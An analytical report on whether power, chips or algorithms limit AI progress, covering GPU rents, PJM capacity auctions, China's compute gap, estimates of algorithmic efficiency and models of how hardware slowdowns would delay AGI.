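Old chips are less attractive when power is scarce because they earn less from the same electricity. A B300 rented for $10.85 an hour in late November. A rack of 72 can draw up to 142 kilowatts, so with cooling each chip needs about 2.8 kilowatts and earns roughly $3.90 per kilowatt-hour. An H100 that rents for $2.74 an hour and needs 1.4 kilowatts earns about $2. The comparison is rough because the rents come from different measures, but an owner short only of power could earn almost twice as much from the same electricity by replacing H100s with B300s.

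Few owners seem to be doing this. In March, SemiAnalysis found customers extending H100 contracts through 2028, and in October even the A100, which came out in 2020, cost more to rent than it had in January. The most likely explanation is that owners can't get enough new chips or can't afford them. Only the oldest hardware has clearly lost value. The typical advertised rent for chips from before 2020 fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026).

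### What power costs

The grid operator PJM pays power plants in advance to be available when demand is highest. It sets the price by auction, so the price reflects how scarce PJM expects generating capacity to be. PJM (2025) reported a price of $329.17 per megawatt-day for 2026–27, the highest federal regulators would allow, up from $269.92 the year before in most of its territory. OPIS's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time* gives PJM's estimates of what the price would have been without the cap.

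| Year of supply | Auction price per megawatt-day | Estimated price without the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 | $329.17 | $388.57 |
| 2027–28 | $333.44 | $529.80 |
| 2028–29 | $325.00 | $554.72 |

Utility Dive reports that the shortfall grew from 6.5 GW in the previous auction to 6.8 GW in July's. High prices have attracted little new supply so far. July's auction drew about 525 MW of new resources, down from 774 MW. This supports Musk's view that money can't quickly produce more power, at least on the grid, although the price cap also limits what a new plant can earn.

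These prices are tiny for an AI company, however. At $325 per megawatt-day, capacity for an H100 costs about 2 cents an hour, or about 3 cents without the cap. The risk for data centers is that the region won't have enough power at any price.

SemiAnalysis reported in spring 2026 that AI demand had raised the price of colocation, which is space and power in someone else's data center. AI demand had also raised the prices of memory, fiber-optic cable and gas turbines, so sites with power were one of many things in short supply.

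### Two shortages at once

A company or country can be short of both chips and power because the two aren't always in the same place. Suppose one campus has 100 MW of power but only enough chips to use 80 MW, while another has 80 MW of power and enough chips to use 100 MW. Together they have 180 MW of power and enough chips to use it all, but they use only 160 MW because the first campus is short of chips and the second is short of power.

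Moving the spare chips to the first campus would solve the problem, but that can be difficult because they may belong to another company, and the latest servers need liquid cooling and far more power per rack than an older building can deliver. Singh (2026) notes in *What are dark GPUs* that chips also stand idle because buildings are unfinished or systems are poorly designed. Idle chips are therefore weak evidence about whether the country as a whole has enough electricity.

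Amazon seems to have had both problems at once. While it was storing servers, it reportedly asked its own engineers to use fewer processors and AI chips so that cloud customers could have them. Newsquawk relayed this story from The Information and treats it as unconfirmed. If it is true, Amazon was short of working compute, and either more chips or more power in the right places could have eased the shortage.

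### A bottleneck that keeps moving

People in the industry have named a new bottleneck roughly every year. In 2023 it was TSMC's capacity to package chips. By 2024 Aschenbrenner and Amazon were pointing to power, and Nadella did the same in October 2025. In February 2026 Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors he worried about "power, land, supply chain constraints", a remark collected by Tunguz. The next month Dylan Patel named memory and factory space. In May, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) described strain across the chip supply chain, and by October power was in the headlines again.

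Despite this record, the warnings may still have been right. When one part of a supply chain falls behind, companies spend heavily to expand it, as they did with packaging, and another part becomes the slowest. The people who name the bottleneck also see different parts of the chain. Microsoft and Amazon buy chips years ahead, so they notice when buildings are late, while a small company trying to rent 64 GPUs finds that there are none.

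None of these shortages stopped the world's stock of AI compute from tripling in 2025. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts and found that AI had improved faster than most of them predicted. His own forecasts were bolder than most, but even he expected AI to score only 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

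Progress might have been even faster without the shortages, but anyone who thinks infrastructure is already holding back AGI has to explain why AI kept beating forecasts while they lasted. One possible explanation is that the shortages mostly limited how many people could use the best models, not how good those models were.

### China has the power but not the chips

China is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether power or chips limit AI more. It added over 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, compared with about 40 GW in the United States, but American export controls restrict its access to the best chips and the tools for making them. If power were the main limit, China should be ahead in AI compute.

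Much of China's new capacity is solar, which produces far less on average than its rated output. Musk's rule of thumb is to divide by four or five. Even if all 400 GW were solar, it would produce 80–100 GW on average, more than the 55 GW that all the world's data centers used in 2025. (Musk also said at Davos that China installs over 1,000 GW of solar a year, which is more than twice the capacity it added from all sources in 2024.)

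Yet China has much less compute. Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10%, including chips made in China, went to China. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has 81,000 H100 equivalents of compute and 170 MW of IT power.

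| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 equivalents | 81,000 | 1.1 million |
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Watts per H100 equivalent | 2,100 | 860 |
| Estimated cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Cost per H100 equivalent | $79,000 | $33,000 |

Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its computing capacity, because Huawei's Ascend chips need about 2.4 times as much electricity for the same work. Epoch AI doesn't expect Horinger's efficiency to improve soon. It projects that by early 2028 Horinger will have 351 MW for 141,000 H100 equivalents, or about 2,500 watts each.

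Huawei uses China's abundant electricity to compensate for weaker chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* describes a system that connects 384 Ascend chips. The system performs about 300 quadrillion operations a second, compared with about 180 quadrillion for an Nvidia system with 72 GPUs, but it uses 2.3 times as much power per operation. This works only as long as Huawei can make enough chips, each of which needs memory.

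High-bandwidth memory is Huawei's main limit in 2026, so more power plants would not narrow its gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory to use and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028, Nvidia's advantage in memory should shrink to 11-fold, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte should grow to ninefold. Together, these estimates give Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's total computing power output in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

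Imported chips could close much of the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations, which argues for keeping the export controls, estimates that 3 million H200s sent to China in 2026 would provide more AI compute than China could make until 2028 or 2029. At 1.4 kW each, they would need about 4 GW, or 1% of the generating capacity China added in 2024, so the binding constraint for China is chips.

China's experience shows that plentiful power can't make up for a severe chip shortage. It doesn't show what would happen in a country with plentiful chips and little new power, which is the situation Musk expects in the United States.

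### Why Chinese models are so close behind

China is much closer to America in models than in hardware. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable Chinese model in December 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available American models. In October, Epoch AI put the gap for downloadable models in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

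If China has about a seventh of America's compute and compute triples every year, hardware alone would put China about 21 months behind, rather than three. The comparison is crude, because a country's total compute doesn't determine how much its best lab can use. Benchmarks may also overstate how good Chinese models are, and the comparison leaves out whatever American labs haven't released. But the difference is large, and several other things probably help to explain it.

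China's AI companies have access to more compute than the country's share of the global total suggests. They can rent chips in data centers abroad, which count towards the host country's total, and they also use smuggled chips. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* cites a Financial Times report that the price of restricted Nvidia chips on China's black market more than doubled in the first half of 2026. This suggests that the chips are scarce but still actively traded.

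Chip rents inside China are surprisingly low for a country so short of chips. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports an October offer of 14.58 yuan an hour for H100s on a five-year contract. That is about $2, less than the $2.74 customers elsewhere were paying, although longer contracts usually cost less per hour. Chinese AI companies may have less revenue to spend on chips. They can also rent abroad, which keeps rents at home from rising much above those in other countries.

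The market is tightening, though. Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000* found that the lowest A100 rent around Shanghai rose 8.6% in one day because customers had taken the cheapest machines.

Chinese developers can also learn from American models through distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. This takes much less compute than discovering the same abilities through trial and error. Distillation can narrow a lag to months, but only after someone else has built the stronger model.

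Better methods also reduce the hardware needed for training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, the numbers that it adjusts during training. It uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text, which greatly reduces the calculation required. DeepSeek trained the model in a little under two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. At 1.4 kilowatts each, these chips would need about 3 MW, compared with 27 MW for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek's total leaves out the experiments that led to the design, so developing the model took more hardware than this.

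DeepSeek published its methods, so American labs could adopt them too and use them on far more chips. This kind of efficiency can help a follower keep up, but doesn't give it a lasting advantage.

China is also starting to train models on its own chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, half as many chips as xAI's first Colossus had in 2024. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. But Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

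A severe worldwide shortage of chips or power could delay AGI by more than the few months that Chinese labs lag behind American ones. Chinese labs are short of hardware, but they can copy what works while American labs keep moving ahead. In a worldwide shortage, the leading labs would slow down too, and they would have nobody to copy.

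## How much of AI progress comes from better algorithms rather than more hardware?

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimates that larger training runs produced 60–95% of the improvement in language models between 2012 and 2023, and that better algorithms produced the rest. Algorithms may have contributed more since then, because developers have improved their training data and taught models to reason at length. But the two sources of progress are hard to separate, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms, and the most valuable algorithms save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

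### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute it takes each year to match a given result. For example, matching the image-recognition system AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year.

Language models are harder to compare this way, because developers rarely train a new model to match an old one exactly. Ho and colleagues instead fitted a scaling law that includes time:

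*L* = *E* + *A* / (*N* × 2<sup>*t*/*T*<sub>N</sub></sup>)<sup>α</sup> + *B* / (*D* × 2<sup>*t*/*T*<sub>D</sub></sup>)<sup>β</sup>

*L* is the model's error in predicting the next token, *N* its number of parameters, *D* its number of training tokens, and *t* the time since a reference date. For a given *N* and *D*, better algorithms double the effective number of parameters every *T*<sub>N</sub> months and the effective number of tokens every *T*<sub>D</sub> months. The other symbols are constants, including *E*, the error that would remain however large the model and its training data became.

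Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*. Suppose that *T*<sub>N</sub> is 24 months and *T*<sub>D</sub> is 12 months. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens takes 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Two years later, a developer could get the same error with half the parameters and a quarter of the tokens, which takes 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. That is an eighth of the original compute, so the requirement has halved every eight months.

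These doubling times are invented, but the result is close to what Ho and colleagues found. They used the scores of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikipedia articles and another standard collection of English text, and tried about 90 versions of the formula. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), so efficiency improved about 2.7-fold a year (1.8-fold to 6.3-fold). The twofold-to-sixfold range that Bengio and colleagues give probably comes from the same study.

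At this pace, algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to about a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, because no comparison in the data shows a compute saving as large as 10,000-fold.

The 60–95% figure comes from a separate calculation, which averages each change's contribution across every order in which the changes could have happened. For example, about 81% of the improvement from a 2012 model to GPT-3 came from more parameters and data, and 19% from using them more efficiently.

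### Why the estimates disagree

Later studies mostly used benchmark scores instead of next-word prediction, and several found faster progress. The table draws on a February 2026 survey by Epoch AI and on newer experimental work.

| Basis of the estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Benchmark scores, statistical model | 6× | 2–50× |
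| Benchmark scores, direct comparisons | 10× | 2–400× |
| Later models that matched a leader's score | 20× | 2–200× |
| Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1× | Not given |
| Anson Ho's overall best guess | 10× | 2–50× |

The first range is wider than the original study's because Epoch AI recalculated it with updated data. The second and third rows come from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale and describes its direct comparisons as "quite unreliable".

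Estimating algorithmic progress by comparing models directly can give badly wrong results because so few models are compared. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that gap reflected one month of algorithmic progress, the same rate would multiply efficiency by 244 million over a year, which hasn't happened. OpenAI may have had better methods than xAI all along.

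Statistical models avoid this problem by making assumptions, which can also be wrong. Ho and colleagues assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could have biased the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls Whitfill's argument a potentially devastating rebuttal of his own paper.

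Benchmarks are another difficulty because developers can train models to do well on the tests without making them equally useful elsewhere. Still, most of the estimates put algorithmic progress at twofold a year or more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold in 2025, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The disagreement matters for forecasts. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modeled whether AI research could become self-accelerating and found that uncertainty about this rate affected the result more than all the other inputs combined.

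### Savings that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT looked for the source of the 22,000-fold gain. They removed one improvement at a time from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements made less than a twofold difference. Together, they made the model 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the main design for language models before the Transformer. Multiplying the individual savings would have predicted 21.7-fold, so some of the improvements overlap. Adding other researchers' estimates for innovations the MIT team didn't test brought the total to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000.

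They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and found that the gap between them widened with scale. To reach one level of error, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. To reach a lower, more demanding level, it needed 29 times less. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, gives these savings:

| Change | Compute saved at 2023 scale |
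|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352× |
| A better balance between model size and data | 3.7× |
| All the other changes studied | 2.6× |
| Total | About 3,360× |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both save more compute in larger runs. In a run of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, all the changes together might reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 20, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would predict over ten years.

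This means that measured efficiency can rise without any new invention. Suppose a developer trains ever larger versions of one modern design, using about four times as much compute each year. The MIT team estimates that the design's advantage over an LSTM would grow 63% a year, because the gap widens with scale. Its advantage over an ordinary Transformer would stay at twofold. If compute only doubled each year, the same relationship implies that the advantage over the LSTM would grow about 27% a year.

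Many forecasts overlook how algorithmic progress depends on investment in hardware. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), multiplies yearly gains of 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and threefold from algorithms to get growth in effective compute of roughly tenfold a year. This calculation may describe the past correctly, but it can't show how fast algorithms would improve if investment in hardware stalled, because some of the threefold gain may have come from that investment.

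Genewein and colleagues also attribute most algorithmic progress to many small improvements, whereas the MIT team attributes it to two large ones. The MIT experiments are the more direct test, but they are very small because, according to Epoch AI, the team was short of compute. The LSTM runs used less than 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so the results for 2023 are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. The two large changes would still account for most of the gain if the difference between the designs' scaling trends were 25% larger or smaller than measured.

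### Better data

Better training data may explain much of the progress that new model designs and larger training runs can't. Ho points out that efficiency gains of tenfold a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. The two models' designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. But developers have also replaced raw web pages with carefully filtered text and examples written by other models to teach particular skills.

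Distillation shows how large these savings can be. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model it copied and took about 3% as much compute to train. But that figure leaves out the compute used to train the original model, so part of the apparent gain from better software comes from that earlier compute.

Better data also explains recent progress better than larger scale does. Ho noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if algorithms improve mainly because training runs get larger. If developers can keep improving their data without larger models, algorithmic progress will depend less on hardware than the MIT results suggest.

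### Cheaper models and better models

The largest figures for AI efficiency measure how quickly existing abilities become cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

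How fast costs fall varies by subject, and the decline slows with time. Costs fell 7–10-fold a year for games and 16–19-fold for mathematics. They fell 75-fold a year when a score was new, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up.

Only part of this decline comes from algorithms. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell 5–10-fold a year. To isolate algorithms, it looked only at open models, where competition leaves little room for extra profit, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. This left a decline of about threefold a year. Multiplying this by Genewein and colleagues' 1.5-fold for hardware gives 4.5-fold. The remaining factor of nearly three needed to reach 13-fold could come from competition, better ways of running the models, or faster algorithmic progress at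 companies that keep their methods secret.

None of these prices directly measures progress towards AGI, because AGI would be a new ability. New abilities have become more expensive to develop. Training costs for leading language models have risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. New abilities can also cost more to use. In one independent test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task, up from $3.14 for the previous version, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026).

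A better measure of algorithmic progress toward AGI is how much more capable models become when training compute stays the same. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also estimates this, but the results range from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its own scale, with a median of about 0.4. The evidence is therefore weakest for the kind of algorithmic progress that matters most for AGI.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

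Since late 2024, developers have made large gains with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. This teaches models to work through a problem at length before they answer. On some science and mathematics benchmarks, the first reasoning models did as well as ordinary models trained with about ten times more compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the Transformer brought a gain of about the same size. Most estimates of algorithmic progress capture such gains poorly, because companies publish little about their compute use after pre-training.

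OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on using reinforcement learning to teach a smaller model to reason. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected that training compute would probably rise again with GPT-6, as OpenAI scaled up reinforcement learning as well.

Reasoning also moves some of the cost from training to inference, since a model that thinks for longer uses more compute on every question, so part of the progress might come from spending more per task. But the AI safety group Redwood Research found that the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling about every three months even among models that stayed under strict cost limits. This result may somewhat overstate AI's abilities, because models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, but it still suggests that higher spending per task isn't the main reason models can do longer tasks.

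### The compute that research needs

According to Denain and Wu's figures, about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. In 2025, about half of the company's compute went to R&D. If the 90% share still held, this other work used around 45% of OpenAI's total compute that year, and final training runs used about 5%.

Researchers may need less compute than heavy spending on it suggests. Companies with a lot of hardware may use it carelessly, and AlexNet and the Transformer, which Sutskever cites as examples, show that important ideas can come from small experiments. DeepSeek found large savings with relatively few chips.

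The stronger argument is that small experiments can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Good ideas can also look bad at small scale. Some older designs were more efficient than the Transformer in small runs, so a lab limited to small runs might have rejected the Transformer. Reinforcement learning for reasoning would probably have done little for a model as weak as GPT-2. In each case, researchers might need a lot of compute to discover that an idea works, even if they needed little to come up with it.

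A shortage of power or chips could slow algorithmic progress by leaving companies unable to test new methods, but nobody knows by how much. Epoch AI suggests studying what happens to software progress when researchers run short of compute, which would provide much better evidence than the historical trends.

### Why efficiency hasn't reduced power use

Better algorithms lower the power needed for each task, but total power use also depends on how many tasks people give to AI. Suppose a new method halves both the compute and the price of an answer. Power use falls by a quarter if people then ask for 50% more answers, but rises by half if they ask for three times as many as before. Economists call the second outcome the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

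AI has followed the second pattern so far. By September 2026, people were using more than 25 times as many tokens as a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Even if every token had become 13 times cheaper, total spending would have almost doubled. Tokens are only a rough guide to power use, because a small model uses much less energy per token than a large one. Some of the growth would have happened without lower prices, because AI agents became more capable during the year.

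More efficient hardware hasn't reduced total power use either. OpenAI's power capacity grew more than ninefold in two years, even though its newer chips needed much less power for the same work.

Companies have several reasons to use the compute they save. Cheaper answers make new products affordable, such as agents that work on a task for hours. Better methods also increase what a company can earn from each gigawatt, so investors have more reason to pay for the next one. A company that used efficiency gains to shrink its training runs would fall behind competitors that used them to train better models. Genewein and colleagues add that some uses are competitive. If AI makes hacking cheaper, attackers will use more AI and defenders will have to do the same.

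Companies with some of the best algorithms are still buying hardware quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year.

Efficiency gains could still outpace demand in the long run if demand growth slows. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) added AI to a model of the energy system and the economy. With no efficiency gains, American AI data centers in the model use about 420 terawatt-hours in 2030 and 830 in 2050, or roughly 10% of the country's electricity. When computing efficiency doubles every 2.3 years until 2035, their electricity use falls so low that Kim and colleagues call the result implausible.

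That rate of improvement is about 34% a year, well within what chips have achieved. Power use has still risen rapidly, so the model probably underestimates how fast demand grows. It assumes, based partly on studies of internet services, that a 10% fall in price increases the use of AI by only about 7%. Cheaper computing would then reduce total spending on AI, but spending has risen as computing has become cheaper. The model is more useful for showing that demand could overtake efficiency decades earlier or later, depending on how widely people adopt AI and how long efficiency keeps improving.

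### How much power could algorithms replace?

For a fixed level of ability, algorithms can replace a great deal of power. Suppose the first model capable of some task needs a 10 GW training run. With no improvement in chips, the power needed to match it two years later depends on how fast algorithms improve:

| Efficiency gain per year | Power needed after two years |
|---|---|
| 1.5× | 4.4 GW |
| 3× | 1.1 GW |
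| 10× | 0.1 GW |

The lowest rate roughly matches the MIT team's 76-fold gain over 11 years in small runs, and the highest is Ho's best guess. If the highest is right, a company that couldn't get 10 GW could reach the same ability two years later with less power than xAI's first Colossus used in 2024. At the lowest rate, it would still need a site several times larger than any operating today, or several sites working together.

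The higher rates are also the least certain to hold when power is scarce, because researchers measured them while training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Algorithms might not improve as quickly if training runs stopped growing.

Better algorithms may therefore reduce the infrastructure needed to reach AGI without making infrastructure less scarce. If a breakthrough brought AGI within reach of a 1 GW training run, companies could train it at existing sites, but they would then want many more gigawatts to run it.

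## If hardware growth slowed, how much later would AGI arrive?

If AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as developers have today, cutting hardware growth from fourfold to twofold a year would delay it by between one and a half and four years. The delay would be shorter if algorithms kept improving as fast with less hardware. AI that does AI research might also shorten it, if it can make progress without many more experiments. The 10,000 figure is an assumption, because nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs.

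### A worked example

Suppose again that hardware grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so that effective compute grows twelvefold. The time to reach a target is the logarithm of the target divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth:

years = log(10,000) ÷ log(4 × 3) = 4 ÷ 1.08 = 3.7

If hardware growth fell to twofold a year and algorithms kept their pace, effective compute would grow sixfold a year and developers would reach the target in 5.1 years. But algorithms would probably slow down too. Hardware that doubles every year takes two years to grow fourfold. If algorithms also took two years instead of one to improve threefold, developers would reach the target in 7.4 years, twice as long as with no slowdown.

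| Hardware growth per year | Years if algorithms keep their pace | Years if algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 3× | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| 2× | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| 1.5× | 6.1 | 12.7 |

The 1.5-fold rate is roughly what Epoch AI expected for OpenAI if lead times keep getting longer.

The assumed target has a precedent in a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Tom Davidson's best guess there was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do 20% of them, though it is hard to say where today's models stand on his scale. Each tenfold increase in the target adds 4 to 11 months to the delay from halved hardware growth. The delay is 0.7 to 1.9 years if AGI needs only 100 times today's effective compute, and 2.2 to 5.6 years if it needs a million times.

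The delay also depends on when the slowdown starts. After two more years of twelvefold annual growth, developers would need only another 69-fold increase to reach the 10,000-fold target. A slowdown that began then would delay AGI by 0.7 to 1.7 years.

A temporary shortage would delay AGI much less than slower growth would. If the United States had 80 GW for AI in 2030 instead of 100 GW, it would be seven months behind the trend in power. But with effective compute growing sixfold a year, developers would be only about six weeks behind. Infrastructure could therefore delay AGI by years only if it slowed hardware growth for years.

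### Longer tasks with less compute

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of software tasks that AI can complete. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how this trend would change if compute grew more slowly.

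In their model, a time horizon depends on effective training compute, and algorithms improve according to

rate of improvement ∝ *A*<sup>1−β</sup> × *E*<sup>λ</sup>

where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is the compute used for experiments. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means that extra experiments help more. If *E* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of algorithms as well, and time horizons take twice as long to double. The worked example makes the same assumption when it arrives at 7.4 years.

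The model also implies that a given increase in training compute always multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each made up of models that differ in size but were built with the same methods. The prediction held fairly well across about four orders of magnitude of compute, although the gains shrank slightly for the largest models.

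One forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 projection of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend, and 80% of the time seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. If gains in the largest models really are shrinking, AI would reach 50% reliability even on week-long tasks seven years late instead of two.

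These delays come from OpenAI's spending plans, so they don't measure the effect of a power shortage. The projection is also more than a year old, and the industry has since raised its spending plans sharply. The model's strongest assumption is that compute alone limits research. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. They didn't account for AI systems that do research, which could change the result much more.

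### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

AI does part of the research in the model that the AI Futures Project uses for its forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the path to superintelligence into three stages:

1. AI takes over coding. The project calls this milestone the Automated Coder, and a company has reached it when it would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.
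2. AI develops research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher.
3. AI does all AI research and improves itself.

At every stage, researchers and AI use experimental compute to make software more efficient. The model multiplies this efficiency by training compute to get effective compute, which determines how capable the next AI is. Many of the inputs are intuitive guesses, so the project runs the model repeatedly with different values.

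An earlier version predicted AI better than the best human programmers by January 2027. With typical inputs, the December 2025 version moved this to December 2031. About one of the five years came from slower expected growth in the leading company's compute and staff, and another from including experimental compute, which the earlier version left out. Most of the rest came from expecting AI to speed up research less in the meantime. Hardware therefore accounted for at most two years of the change.

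The forecasts have since moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update added two more ways to estimate the date, one of which extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at twofold and the Automated Coder's at 20-fold. He estimated that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months. At that rate, the gain grows from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. If the speed-up in mid-2026 was only 1.2-fold, the same calculation gives spring 2029.

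The other new method extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The AI Futures Project found that both new methods gave dates close to its forecast from time horizons, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

If an Automated Coder arrives in 2028 or 2029, AI will start to do much of the research before the power shortages that some forecasters expect in the 2030s, though an Automated Coder isn't AGI. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a slightly later date, assuming that compute keeps growing and algorithms keep improving at current rates. The date it predicts depends mainly on how quickly software research gets harder and how quickly AI takes over research tasks.

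Recent progress makes it harder to tie time horizons to compute as closely as Whitfill and colleagues do. By late 2025 horizons were doubling about every four months, although, as Ho noted, training compute was growing little. Kokotajlo's preferred explanation is that companies rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning from 2024. They can't keep doing so once it takes up most of their training compute, so he expected the pace to fall back towards its long-run average. If he is right, the recent acceleration is weak evidence of how AI would progress if hardware grew slowly for years.

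### Replacing experiments with researchers

AI that can do research would give companies far more research labor. It would reduce their need for hardware only if they could use that labor to get by with less computing for experiments, for instance by designing better experiments or stopping failed ones sooner. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, a shortage of either limits output however much there is of the other.

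If compute and labor have equal weight, a standard formula for the speed of research is

speed = (½*K*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*L*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where *K* is compute, *L* is labor and σ is the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and the formula becomes

speed = 2 ÷ (1/*K* + 1/*L*)

Suppose that compute stays at 1. With labor also at 1, the speed is 1. Four times as much labor raises it to 1.6, and ten times as much raises it to 1.8. Even a million times as much labor can't quite double it. The cap depends heavily on the elasticity:

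| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed-up with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 0.71 | 6× |
| 0.83 | 32× |
| 0.91 | 1,000× |
| 1 or more | No maximum |

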